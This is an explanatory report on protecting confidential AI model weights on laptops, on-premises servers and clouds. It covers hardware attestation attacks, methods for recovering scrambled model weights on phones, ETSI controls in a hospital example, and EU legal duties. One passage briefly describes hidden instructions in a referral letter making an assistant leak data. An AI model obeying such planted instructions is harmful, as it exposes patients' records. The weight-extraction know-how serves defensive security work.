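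Intel told the researchers that no update could change the encryption on existing chips, so changing it would require new hardware. Intel offers an integrity mode that can help against attacks such as Battering RAM, but lists it only for processors newer than those on which the researchers demonstrated that attack. The owner of an affected server would therefore have to replace the server to use this mode.

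The vendors' position is reasonable for a well-run data centre. The provider can use guards, locks and cameras, and can have different people repair and administer the machines. An attacker would then need help from several employees, and would have to install an interposer and leave it running unnoticed. The provider could still attack its own customers, so they have to trust it as an organisation. Secure hardware mainly protects customers from a single dishonest employee or an intruder who gets in over the network.

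On a customer's site, the same person may have physical access to the server, administer it and want to extract the model. If a developer installs a confidential model in the law firm's basement, the firm's administrator can open the server's case outside working hours, attach the interposer and spend months learning to use it. This would defeat the protection the developer was relying on.

A guarded building also helps only if the key holder knows the server is inside it. An ordinary attestation report does not give the machine's location. With a forged report, an attacker could present a computer in a garage as a genuine server in a data centre. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to check how well the machines are physically protected, and says platform owners can identify the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues say some services are adopting similar defences, either verifying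 that a machine is in a secure cloud or accepting only named processors from known places.

Apple's list of hardware serves a similar purpose. A key from an Intel processor outside the list should not help an attacker, who would also have to forge evidence from a second maker. Google Cloud has arranged for DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, to attest to Google's systems independently, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). Customers therefore no longer have to rely only on Google's evidence about its own machines, although DigiCert's signature alone would not reveal an interposer.

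These defences work less well on an organisation's own servers. A developer can use a list of approved processors to confirm that the customer has the machine it delivered, but not to rule out that the customer has tampered with it. The developer also needs other measures, such as regular inspections or a case that detects tampering, which Cirrascale says it provides for Gemini. It can also keep its most valuable model in its own data centre and give the customer a less valuable one.

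Under a requirement only to "run the model in a trusted execution environment", a machine would count as equally safe whether or not an attacker could touch it. A better requirement would specify who must be unable to read the weights and whether those people have physical access to the machine.

### Fitting a model into a phone's protected area

Phones have protected areas too, but designers built them for small jobs such as storing keys and checking fingerprints. Even a compressed language model of 4 gigabytes is eight times the 512 megabytes that Intel's earlier design for personal computers could protect. Permanently reserving 4 gigabytes would leave less memory for the phone's other apps. The protected area also may not be able to use the phone's AI chip, and running the whole model on the main processor is much slower.

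Developers have therefore tried splitting the model. The protected area runs the layers that seem most sensitive, and the phone's GPU runs the rest without that protection. A thief who copies the exposed layers should then have an incomplete model.

In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested existing ways of splitting a model and found them much less secure than their designers believed. If the developer adapted a public model, an attacker can download that model, use its layers in place of the hidden ones, and train the combination until it behaves like the developer's version. The exposed layers can also help an attacker work out whether a particular record was used in training. Protecting more layers makes both attacks harder but slows the phone down, and the best compromise varied with the model and the data.

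The researchers proposed deciding on the split before training. In their design, called TEESlice, the developer leaves the public model unchanged and trains small additional pieces on the private data. Only these pieces run inside the protected area. The public model can run outside it because anyone can already download that model. The researchers found this as secure as protecting the entire model, with much less slowdown. But a developer has to train the model this way from the start, so the method does not help with a finished model whose private and public knowledge are mixed together.

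Other designs scramble the exposed weights instead, and keep the information needed to unscramble them in the protected area. A 2025 study, *Game of Arrows*, showed how to undo several such methods. Suppose one row of a public model's weights is (3, 4), the developer's training changes it to (3.1, 4.0), and the scrambling doubles it to (6.2, 8.0) and moves it to another position. Drawn as arrows on a graph, the scrambled row and the public row still point in almost the same direction. An attacker can compare directions to match each scrambled row with its public counterpart, and then recover the private weights. The study also proposed a scrambling method that hides the direction.

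*TZ-LLM* runs the whole model in the phone's protected area, which borrows memory and the AI chip while the model is running and returns them to other apps afterwards. This prevents the owner from using software to read any of the weights, but it needs changes to the phone's system software that an ordinary app developer cannot make. The owner also still holds the phone and could measure the chip's radio emissions, which protecting memory does not stop.

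## How does one requirement become different controls, and who carries them out?

Secure hardware protects a model only if someone sets it up, installs its updates and eventually erases it. ETSI's AI baseline, EN 304 223, states requirements for this work in the same words for every environment. But the tasks needed to meet them, and who carries them out, depend heavily on where the model runs.

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that summarises referral letters and patient records. A software company has adapted a language model with its own confidential data and sells the assistant in three forms. The hospital can install it on staff laptops, run it on its own servers, or subscribe to a cloud service that the company runs on machines rented from a cloud provider. In ETSI's terms, the company is the Developer in all three cases. The hospital is the System Operator when the assistant runs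 on its laptops or servers. For the cloud service, the company is also a System Operator, and the hospital probably still is one.

For each provision in the baseline, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) suggests controls for four scenarios: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detection system, a provider that sells access to its model, and a small organisation that releases its model openly. None of them runs on a laptop or phone, although ETSI had promised case studies "across a variety of deployment environments", according to Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025). ETSI also left out how to verify conformity, so the evidence in the following tables is what a tester might reasonably accept, not something ETSI has prescribed.

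### Confidential weights and query limits

| Protecting weights | Staff laptops | Hospital's servers | Company's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Encrypt the model with a key tied to each laptop's security chip | Encrypt the model, and release the key only after attestation | Restrict which employees can read the weights, and raise an alarm at large transfers |
| Who carries it out | The company, while the hospital manages the laptops | The company, while the hospital guards the server room | The company, while the cloud provider guards the building |
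| Evidence | A tester with administrator rights fails to copy the weights in an agreed time | The server gets no key after a tester alters its software, and inspectors find no tampering | The list of people with access is short and current, and a test transfer sets off the alarm |
| Residual risk | A skilled owner or thief reads the weights from memory | Someone with access to the room attacks the hardware | A trusted employee, or an intruder using their account, copies the weights |

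ETSI requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights, and its guide refers readers to its advice on sensitive data for examples. That advice is to encrypt the data, limit access by role and watch for unusual activity, for instance with an alert for high-volume downloads. Such an alert works well in the company's cloud, because the weights should rarely leave it. On the laptops, every installation is a large download, so the company needs to protect a file that it has deliberately handed over.

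The provision also places the duty on Developers alone, although the hospital's administrators control the laptops and the server room. Another provision requires System Operators to protect sensitive data, which the guide says includes a model's parameters. The company would still be wise to write the hospital's responsibilities into the contract.

| Limiting queries | Staff laptops | Hospital's servers | Company's cloud |
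|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Accept requests only from approved programs on the same laptop | Limit the requests from each member of staff | Limit the requests from each account, and look for accounts that act together |
| Who carries it out | The company, in the app's design | The hospital, with a function that the company supplies | The company |
| Evidence | A scan from another computer finds nothing that answers | A test account that exceeds the limit gets no more answers | The same test, then a second one with the requests spread over 20 accounts |
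| Residual risk | Whoever holds the laptop can send unlimited queries | An administrator switches the limit off | An imitator with enough accounts stays below every limit |

This requirement applies only if a Developer offers an API to external customers or collaborators. It clearly covers the cloud service but not the laptop version. The hospital's servers are harder to classify because the company supplies the software that answers requests, but the hospital operates it for its own staff. The hospital still has good reason to set a limit, because without one, someone with a stolen password could summarise thousands of patient records overnight.

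For a provider that sells access to its model, ETSI suggests a limit of "X requests per minute per user" and leaves the number open. A tester can confirm that a limit exists, but cannot judge the number without knowing what the limit is meant to prevent. A limit of 20 requests a minute, for example, still allows 28,800 a day.

### Published hashes

| Verifying the model | Staff laptops | Hospital's servers | Company's cloud |
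|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Publish a hash of each version, and check it whenever the app loads the model | Publish a hash, and compare it with the file before installation | Keep hashes internally, and check them whenever a server loads the model |
| Who carries it out | The company, which also builds the check into the app | The company publishes, and the hospital's IT staff compare | The company |
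| Evidence | The app rejects a copy in which a tester has changed one byte | The IT staff have a record of each check, and reject an altered file | The company's records show the approved hash on every server |
| Residual risk | Someone who controls the laptop disables the check | Someone replaces the file after installation | The company changes the model without the hospital noticing |

This is the easiest of the six requirements to test, because a hash either matches or does not. ETSI suggests that the publisher of an open model post the hash on the model-sharing platform, its own website and its code repository. An attacker who replaces the file on the platform would then have to change the hash in the other two places as well.

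Meeting one requirement can complicate another. If the company encrypts the model with a different key for each laptop, every encrypted file has a different hash, so no single published hash can match them all. The company would need to publish the hash of the unencrypted model, and the app would have to check the model against it after decryption.

In the cloud, the requirement may not apply, because ETSI limits it to components that a Developer makes available to others, and the hospital never receives the file. The provision therefore helps least in the cloud, where the hospital also knows least about which model is answering. Attestation against a public list of software, as in Apple's service, could help, but ETSI does not require it here.

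### Updates and the devices that miss them

ETSI requires Developers to provide security updates where possible and to notify System Operators, who must deliver the updates to End-users. Developers also need a contingency plan for systems they cannot update.

| Updating | Staff laptops | Hospital's servers | Company's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Install signed updates automatically, in stages | Test each update, then install it, with staff on call for urgent ones | Update all the servers, in stages |
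| Who carries it out | The company writes the updates, and the hospital delivers them | The company writes the updates, and the hospital installs them | The company |
| Evidence | A daily count of laptops on each version | The time from release to installation for recent urgent updates | Dated records, and a tester's failed attempt to use the old flaw |
| Residual risk | Some laptops stay offline or fail to update | Attackers use the flaw before the hospital installs the update | An update changes the assistant's behaviour, and the hospital cannot postpone it |

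A few slow devices can account for much of the danger. Imagine that the company has sold the laptop version widely and that a million devices need an urgent update. Every 10 days, half of the devices that are still unpatched install it. After *t* days, the number still unpatched is

*U*(*t*) = 1,000,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/10)

If one device left unpatched for one day counts as one device-day, the total exposure is the area under this curve:

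1,000,000 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4 million device-days

Half the devices are safe within 10 days, but the average exposure is 14.4 days because some take much longer. After 30 days, 125,000 devices are still vulnerable.

For the chatbot scenario, ETSI suggests fixing critical vulnerabilities in third-party components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30. A cloud company that took the full 48 hours would leave a million users vulnerable for two days, a total of 2 million user-days. In the laptop example, about 871,000 devices would still be unpatched after 48 hours, even if the company had released the update immediately. However, the totals for the two examples measure only time, and one successful attack on the cloud service could expose far more people than an attack on a laptop.

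The calculation also assumes that every device updates eventually. If 50,000 of the million never do, perhaps because their disks are full or their owners have turned updates off, they add about 18 million device-days in the first year, more than the other 950,000 devices combined. The company should therefore track which devices miss updates as well as how quickly most devices install them.

For these devices, the contingency plan matters more than the update. ETSI's guide describes a fraud detection model on an old platform that nobody can upgrade, so its operator isolates the system on the network and monitors it more closely. The hospital could similarly block laptops with an old version from opening its patient records. This would protect the records on its servers, but not any documents already on the laptops.

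In the guide, ETSI also suggests giving users at least one month's notice before changing a model, so that they can test the new one. If only a new model can fix a serious flaw, the company cannot both give a month's notice and fix the flaw within days. The hospital and the company need to settle this conflict in advance. Their contract could allow shorter notice for urgent security changes.

### Logs that reveal too much

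| Logging | Staff laptops | Hospital's servers | Company's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Record security events, and send them when the laptop reconnects | Record who used which document and when, and copy the log to a separate system | Record the use of each account, and give the hospital its own entries |
| Who carries it out | The hospital, with a function that the company supplies | The hospital | The company, while the hospital reviews its entries |
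| Evidence | A tester works offline, reconnects, and finds every action in the hospital's log | Investigators can reconstruct a staged incident, and an administrator cannot erase the copy | The entries for a test account match what the tester did |
| Residual risk | A lost laptop takes its latest entries with it | The log itself reveals information about patients and staff | The hospital sees only what the company recorded and shared |

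ETSI requires System Operators to log "system and user actions" but does not specify how much detail to record. For a chatbot, ETSI suggests recording times, session identifiers and response times. It advises against keeping full prompts and answers unless the operator anonymises them or needs them to investigate a fault.

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reached a different conclusion from the same standard. Its *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* describes a government department that lets staff use a supplier's assistant in their browsers. The department turns on the most detailed logging available, including each user's identity, prompts and answers. Staff may not submit personal data or case files, so the full log should be less sensitive than a full log at the hospital would be. The hospital's assistant exists to process personal data, so the approach in ETSI's guide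 suits it better.

If hidden instructions in a referral letter made the assistant leak information, investigators would need to find the letter, and a log without any text would make that harder. The hospital could log an identifier for each document instead of its contents. Investigators could then open the original in the records system, where the usual access rules apply.

Logging conflicts most with privacy when doctors use their own laptops. A doctor might summarise a patient's record in the morning and a letter from their divorce lawyer in the evening. With a complete log, the hospital could see both. The hospital could require a separate work account and log only what happens there, or it could provide laptops and keep the assistant off personal ones. The first option is cheaper, but a doctor might paste a patient's letter into the private account by mistake, and the hospital's log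 would not show it.

The owner of a laptop can also delete log entries before they reach the hospital. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends signing the log, but this reveals only changes to entries that still exist. Numbering the entries helps, because if the hospital receives entry 46 straight after entry 40, it knows that five are missing. However, an owner who deletes the five latest entries and resets the counter leaves no gap, so the laptop's security chip should keep the count.

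### Erasing a laptop that is missing

| Disposal | Staff laptops | Hospital's servers | Company's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Destroy the encryption keys, then delete the model, documents and settings | Delete the model, search index, logs and backups, and wipe the disks | Delete the hospital's documents, logs and settings, and revoke its access keys |
| Who carries it out | The hospital | The hospital | The company, with confirmation from the cloud provider |
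| Evidence | A signed confirmation from each laptop, and a failed attempt to recover data from a sample | A deletion record for each item, and the same recovery test on a sample of disks | Written confirmation, and a failed attempt to use the old account |
| Residual risk | Some laptops never receive the command | A forgotten backup survives | The hospital cannot inspect the company's backups |

ETSI requires a Developer or System Operator that decommissions a system to involve the Data Custodians and to delete the data and configuration details securely. The hospital is a Data Custodian because it controls who may use the patient records, so the company must involve the hospital when it deletes the data.

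The Irish guidance shows how the work of deletion shifts when a supplier provides the AI. In NCSC-IE's example of a department hosting its own chatbot, the department plans how to delete the weights, search data, prompts and logs, and how to check that they have been deleted. In the example with a supplier's assistant, the supplier confirms that it has deleted the stored prompts and answers after the agreed period. The department has much less to do, but it has to rely on that confirmation.

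A lost laptop is harder to wipe because it must first receive the hospital's command. A thief can prevent that by keeping the laptop offline or moving its disk to another computer. If the hospital loses 20 laptops and receives confirmation that 15 were wiped, it can accurately report only 15 as wiped and must list the other five as unknown. A tester should not accept a record of the commands sent as evidence that the laptops were wiped.

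The hospital can reduce this uncertainty before anything goes missing. For example, each laptop's key could expire unless the laptop contacts the hospital every seven days. A thief who kept the laptop offline would then have at most a week to break in, provided the security chip enforced the limit and ignored changes to the laptop's clock. A shorter period would be safer, but would lock out staff who work without a connection. Expiry also doesn't protect data that the thief has already copied in readable form.

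### Who is responsible when the user is a consumer?

Suppose a patient buys the laptop version to summarise their own medical letters. ETSI's definition of a System Operator covers only a "business or organization", although its definitions of Developers and Data Custodians include individuals. The patient is therefore an End-user. ETSI gives End-users only one duty of their own, to protect sensitive data.

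If the company keeps the app up to date, it probably becomes the System Operator. This works well for updates but badly for logging, because the company would have to record what a patient does with their medical letters. It could keep the log on the laptop and ask the patient to share it after an incident, but it would learn of many attacks late or not at all.

If the patient instead downloads an open model and runs it with free software, there may be no System Operator, and so nobody with a duty to keep logs or deliver updates. The makers of the model and the software can publish fixes, but only the patient can install them, and ETSI does not require that.

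### Dividing the work

The hospital needs a clearer division of duties than ETSI's roles provide, particularly in the cloud, where several organisations can be System Operators at once. The *AI Controls Matrix* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides duties more finely. Cloud service providers supply the infrastructure, and customers are responsible for controls within their own organisations. Other roles include the model provider and the application provider, who builds the product that people use.

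Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* reports that the matrix's first version had 243 controls in 18 domains and marked each control as typically belonging to one party or shared between several. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), the June 2026 version has a model security domain with 13 controls, which cover the model's integrity, protecting its weights and running it securely.

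In the example, the company is both the model provider and the application provider, and the hospital is the customer. When they share a control, each has a different task. If a nurse leaves, the hospital has to close the nurse's account, and the company has to make sure that a closed account no longer works. If either fails, the nurse can still read patient records.

When the assistant moves to the hospital's own servers, the hospital no longer has a cloud provider and takes over most of the provider's tasks. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for secure AI, lists serving a model and providing it as separate roles. Under that division, the hospital now serves the model that the company still provides.

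Under the US Department of Defense's guide to AI cybersecurity (2025), a team that develops a model can inherit controls from the infrastructure beneath it instead of repeating them, but the team should be able to see that infrastructure's known vulnerabilities. The hospital's cloud assistant inherits guards, locks and backup power from the data centre. If the hospital moves the assistant to its own building, it has to provide these controls itself.

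A matrix shows who typically does the work, but the contract determines who has agreed to do it. ETSI recommends that operators obtain assurance from outside parties responsible for part of the risk. In one of ETSI's examples, the makers of a chatbot ask their model provider to commit to encryption, limited logging and no training on customers' data, and they switch to another provider when it refuses. A hospital that cannot negotiate a large provider's terms can still compare them with a competitor's.

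Like ETSI's roles, the matrix does not account for consumers, such as a patient with a laptop, because it makes the customer responsible for controls "within their organization".

### Can anyone test a requirement this general?

Some of these requirements are arguably too vague to test. One tester might accept encryption as "proportionate" protection for the weights, while another might require the laptop to withstand an attack on its hardware. Both could defend their verdict from ETSI's text. This is much less of a problem for hashes, since two testers who change a byte in the model should see the same result.

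The guidance only partly helps a tester, who can measure, for example, whether the company fixes a critical flaw within 48 hours. But ETSI states that its examples are not exhaustive and that organisations may use other solutions, so missing the 48-hour target would not prove a breach of the standard. The tester also has no scenario to follow for the laptops.

Evidence criteria are a stronger answer because they specify what the tester should look for. ETSI's specification for such criteria, TS 104 216, was still in development when ETSI launched the European standard in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The Cloud Security Alliance has published procedures for auditors, organised by role, for its own matrix, including *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026).

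Criteria could make a neutral requirement specific to one technology again, for instance if the only acceptable evidence were a particular kind of encryption. A tester can avoid this by stating who the attacker is, what access they have and how long they may try:

- On a laptop, someone with the device and an administrator's password, but no laboratory equipment, cannot recover the weights in five working days.
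- On the hospital's server, someone with an administrator's password and access to the room cannot recover them in the same time.
- In the cloud, neither a customer nor any single employee can copy them without setting off an alarm.

Each sentence leaves the technical means open but can be tested with a clear result. A pass lets the hospital and the company see exactly what they have tested, but it does not prove that the weights are safe, because a better attacker might succeed on the sixth day.

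Someone still has to choose the attacker and the number of days. If each company chooses for itself, a weak product can pass an easy test. An overlay could set common values for laptops, servers and clouds, which would make results comparable. Whoever maintains the overlay would have to revise the values as attacks improve.

Test results also go out of date, for example if the company replaces the cloud assistant's model the day after the tester examines it. ETSI (2026) explains that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing, so it has published TS 104 008, a method for automated, ongoing assessment.

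### Tailoring by place or by what is at stake

One way to choose protections is by what an attacker could gain or damage. An overlay for laptops would instead treat every model on a laptop alike, whether it is a free download or the company's most valuable asset.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, took this approach to how a developer could protect weights from increasingly capable thieves. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which would be feasible for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded national operations. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with preliminary benchmarks.

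*Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes three of the levels. A system at SL1 can withstand amateurs, and one at SL3 can withstand organised cybercriminals and insiders. SL5 is for a developer that is a state's priority target. The speaker estimated that most leading AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, but this is an informed guess because laboratories do not publish their levels.

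The levels help the company decide where a particular model can acceptably be placed. If the assistant uses an open model unchanged, theft of the weights hardly matters, so laptops are acceptable in that respect. If the company has spent heavily adapting the model, it may want protection against criminals and dishonest insiders. A well-inspected hospital server might provide that, but an ordinary laptop probably would not. If a state would make stealing the model a priority, no control in the laptop column is strong enough, and the company should keep the model in its own data centre.

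The company therefore sets its security target according to the stakes, and whether it can meet that target depends on where the model runs. An overlay written only for laptops might lead the company to add the best available encryption and go ahead, whereas starting from the stakes lets it conclude that it should not put the model on a laptop at all.

Later work shows how much the highest level depends on where the AI runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, argues that developing the most advanced AI requires security standards specific to AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher of the original report, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nevo also expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more capable, so a level that is adequate for the company's model today may be inadequate in a year.

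RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 methods of attack and proposes five levels of protection. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people, and an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation. An overlay for data centres would therefore not address much of this risk.

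Tailoring controls to where a model runs has a practical advantage, because anyone can see whether a model runs on a laptop. A model's value is a matter of judgement, and a company that wants to save money may underestimate it. RAND's levels for weights also cover only one kind of loss, the theft of the weights. An assistant built on a freely downloadable model would have little need to keep its weights secret, but it could still leak patient records or leave an allergy out of a summary.

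The hospital therefore has to assess these stakes separately. The US Department of Defense sets separate objectives for confidentiality, integrity and availability, based on the system's mission, the impact of a failure and the information it handles. It also recommends checking the system's outputs at every re-authorisation to see whether the category still fits. If the hospital's doctors start planning treatment from the assistant's summaries instead of using them to find the right page, a wrong summary becomes more dangerous, even though the model is still on the same laptops.

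## Do laws set the same security duties for all three environments?

In the European Union, only some security duties are the same in all three environments. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bases security duties on what an AI system is for or how capable a model is, wherever it runs. Two other laws depend on how the AI reaches its users. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers companies that sell hardware and software, and the NIS2 Directive covers organisations that run important services. The same assistant can therefore carry different duties as a tablet app, a cloud service and an employer's in-house tool.

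### Duties that follow the risk

The AI Act divides uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam-scoring software and AI for robot-assisted surgery as high-risk.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI to be accurate, robust and secure. It must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must also have measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article does not mention devices, servers or clouds, so software that ranks job applicants has to meet the same requirements in all three places.

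The wording of Article 15 still fits some environments better than others. Its main sentence fits an outsider who interferes with a system better than an owner who takes one apart. A recruiter who copies the model from a tablet is a customer, so may not count as a third party, and copying the model does not change how it works. The provider still cannot ignore copying, because Article 15 also lists attacks on confidentiality.

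Most AI is not high-risk. The law firm's assistant, which only summarises case files, would probably fall outside Article 15 wherever it ran.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. Their providers must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. A common estimate for a language model is

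training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 7 × 10²³, or 7% of the threshold. A model small enough for a phone will therefore usually fall below the threshold, even though the law does not mention phones. If a developer installs a much larger model on a customer's premises, the customer's server room arguably becomes part of the infrastructure the developer must protect.

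### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI because standards and national authorities were not ready, but it did not change the text of Articles 15 or 55. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards are late again.

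| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| CRA: reporting vulnerabilities and incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| CRA: most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

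A high-risk system already on the market before the new duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to each type and model, so a manufacturer that sells one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones. This is likely to help the maker of a sensor that stays the same for years more than a cloud provider that keeps changing its model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

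The amendment also makes security duties depend more on the type of device. Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft, because the laws on those products are supposed to include equivalent requirements. The European Parliament and Council have now moved machinery into this group. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory controller and a recruiter's tablet both run AI on a device, but their security duties will come from different laws.

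For other regulated products, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, if the law covering the product protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

### Product, service or in-house tool

If a software company sells an assistant that ranks job applicants, whether as a tablet app or as a program for an employer's own server, the company is placing a product on the market, so the CRA applies. The CRA covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, according to Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?*. It would not cover an industrial sensor with no network interface, even if the sensor contained AI.

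The company will have to sell the assistant with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It will also have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the assistant for less time. It already has to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. Breaching the CRA can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

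The CRA can also cover a product's processing in the cloud. If the tablet app sends difficult CVs to a larger model on the software company's servers, that processing counts as part of the product on two conditions: the company developed it or took responsibility for its development, and the app needs it for one of its functions. If the app calls another company's standard AI service, the first condition is probably not met, so the service would not be part of the product. The software company would still have to consider the risks of relying on that service.

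If the company withdraws the app and offers the same ranking through a web browser, the CRA no longer applies, even if the servers and the model stay the same. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) quotes the Commission's guidance of July 2026, which excludes software that runs remotely and that users merely access.

NIS2 may apply instead. It covers organisations in listed sectors, including cloud computing, energy and healthcare, generally only if they are medium-sized or larger (roughly, at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover). They must manage risks to their networks and systems with measures such as access control, backups, incident handling and supplier checks. As a directive, NIS2 takes effect through each country's laws, whereas the CRA and the AI Act apply directly. A company with 30 employees and €4 million in turnover that offered the assistant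 only through a browser would normally fall under neither the CRA nor NIS2.

If an employer builds the ranking tool for itself and does not sell it, the CRA does not apply to the tool. However, under the AI Act an organisation that puts high-risk AI into service for its own use is the provider, so it takes on the duties that it could have left to a supplier, including those in Article 15.

| | Sold as a tablet app or server software | Sold as a cloud service in a browser | Built by the employer for itself |
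|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | The software company | The software company | The employer |
| CRA | The software company, including any remote processing that is part of the product | Normally nobody | Nobody, for the tool itself |
| NIS2 | The employer, if it is large enough and in a listed sector | The software company, if it is large enough and counts as a cloud provider; also the employer, if covered | The employer, if it is large enough and in a listed sector |
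| Data protection law (GDPR) | The employer, and the software company if it processes applicants' data for the employer | Both | The employer |

The columns do not match the three deployment environments. Software on the employer's server can belong in the first or the third column, depending on who made it. The GDPR is the most consistent of the four laws, because anyone who processes personal data must protect them appropriately wherever the processing happens. But it covers only personal data, which a confidential model may not contain.

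The boundary between product and service is not always clear. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that many manufacturers have found it hard to tell whether the CRA covers their products. One difficult case is a web page that downloads a small model and runs it on the visitor's laptop, which in engineering terms is on-device AI. The Commission does not treat websites as products, though it accepts that they run on the user's device "to a limited extent". A page that runs an entire language model on the device arguably exceeds that limit.

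### One declaration for two laws

A company that sells the ranking assistant as an app will have to meet the cybersecurity requirements of both the CRA and the AI Act. To avoid duplicate work, the CRA lets the company prove compliance with both at once. The app and the company's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet the CRA's essential requirements. The company must also show in its EU declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes responsibility for compliance, that the app reaches the level of security that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The law then treats the app as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

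This rule was already in Article 12 of the CRA. The European Parliament and Council repeated it in the AI Act, as Article 42(3), to make it easier to find, and specified that the relationship between the two laws should not change. The main duties for recruitment software under the two laws start nine days apart, so a company can prepare for them together.

The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness, which the company has to demonstrate separately. Ordinary software security is also not enough. A company that encrypted its app and fixed every known flaw, but never considered poisoned training data, would not have shown the level of security that Article 15 requires.

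The shortcut is available only for systems within the scope of the CRA. If the company offers the assistant through a browser, it has no CRA declaration to rely on and must prove compliance with Article 15 directly, as must an employer that builds its own tool. The security requirement is the same in all three cases, but the product's provider can also use a CRA declaration to prove compliance.

### How companies show that they comply

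For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the AI Act lets providers assess their own systems. This is much easier with a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence otherwise (the "presumption of conformity"). A company can choose another method, but must then show that its method meets the law.

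No harmonised standard yet gives this presumption for Article 15's cybersecurity duties. CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, under which providers examine their own environment, is intended to do so, but its catalogue entry still marks it as "Not Harmonized". If the standard is published on 12 January 2027 as planned, providers of recruitment software will have less than 11 months to apply it before their duties begin. It will give the presumption only once the Commission has also cited it.

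Even then, the presumption will be narrow, because the draft supports only Article 15(5) and leaves conventional IT security to other standards.

ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, is a European Standard, but that does not make it a harmonised one. The Estonian standards body's entry for it lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. A company can use the baseline to organise its security work and reuse the evidence, but following it does not by itself create a legal presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

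Standards for the CRA are further along. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard was published on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 are in preparation. The published standard sets out general principles for a product's whole life and covers cloud functions that support the product, such as storing a connected camera's recordings. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI started the approval process for 17 more in August.

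A standard is also more useful if different testers reach the same verdict. By early December 2026, there was no sign that ETSI had published TS 104 216, its planned method for testing against its AI baseline. ETSI has already written a test specification for another technology-neutral standard, which covers the security of connected consumer devices. Germany's cybersecurity agency said this specification made test results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. A specification for AI could do the same if it defined tests for each environment.

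### Auditing a system that keeps changing

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), the published specification TS 104 008, describes a method of ongoing assessment with these main steps:

1. The organisation lists the laws, standards and internal rules that its system has to meet.
2. It turns them into measurements with thresholds that software can check.
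3. Software collects evidence from the running system and compares it with the thresholds.
4. The system's conformity status changes when the results do, and the next round of measurements shows whether a repair worked.

An organisation can use the method to assess itself, or have an outside party assess or certify the system. The AI Act does not require the method, but ETSI proposes it as a good way to fulfil the law's aims and expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment.

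The choice of measurement matters most when the AI runs on devices. Suppose the ranking assistant is on 2,000 tablets and a rule requires at least 99% of them to run the approved model. On one day, 1,900 tablets report, and 1,895 of those are running it. If the software ignores the 100 tablets that did not report, the result is 1,895 / 1,900, or 99.7%, and the system passes. If it counts them as failures, the result is 1,895 / 2,000, or 94.8%, and the system fails.

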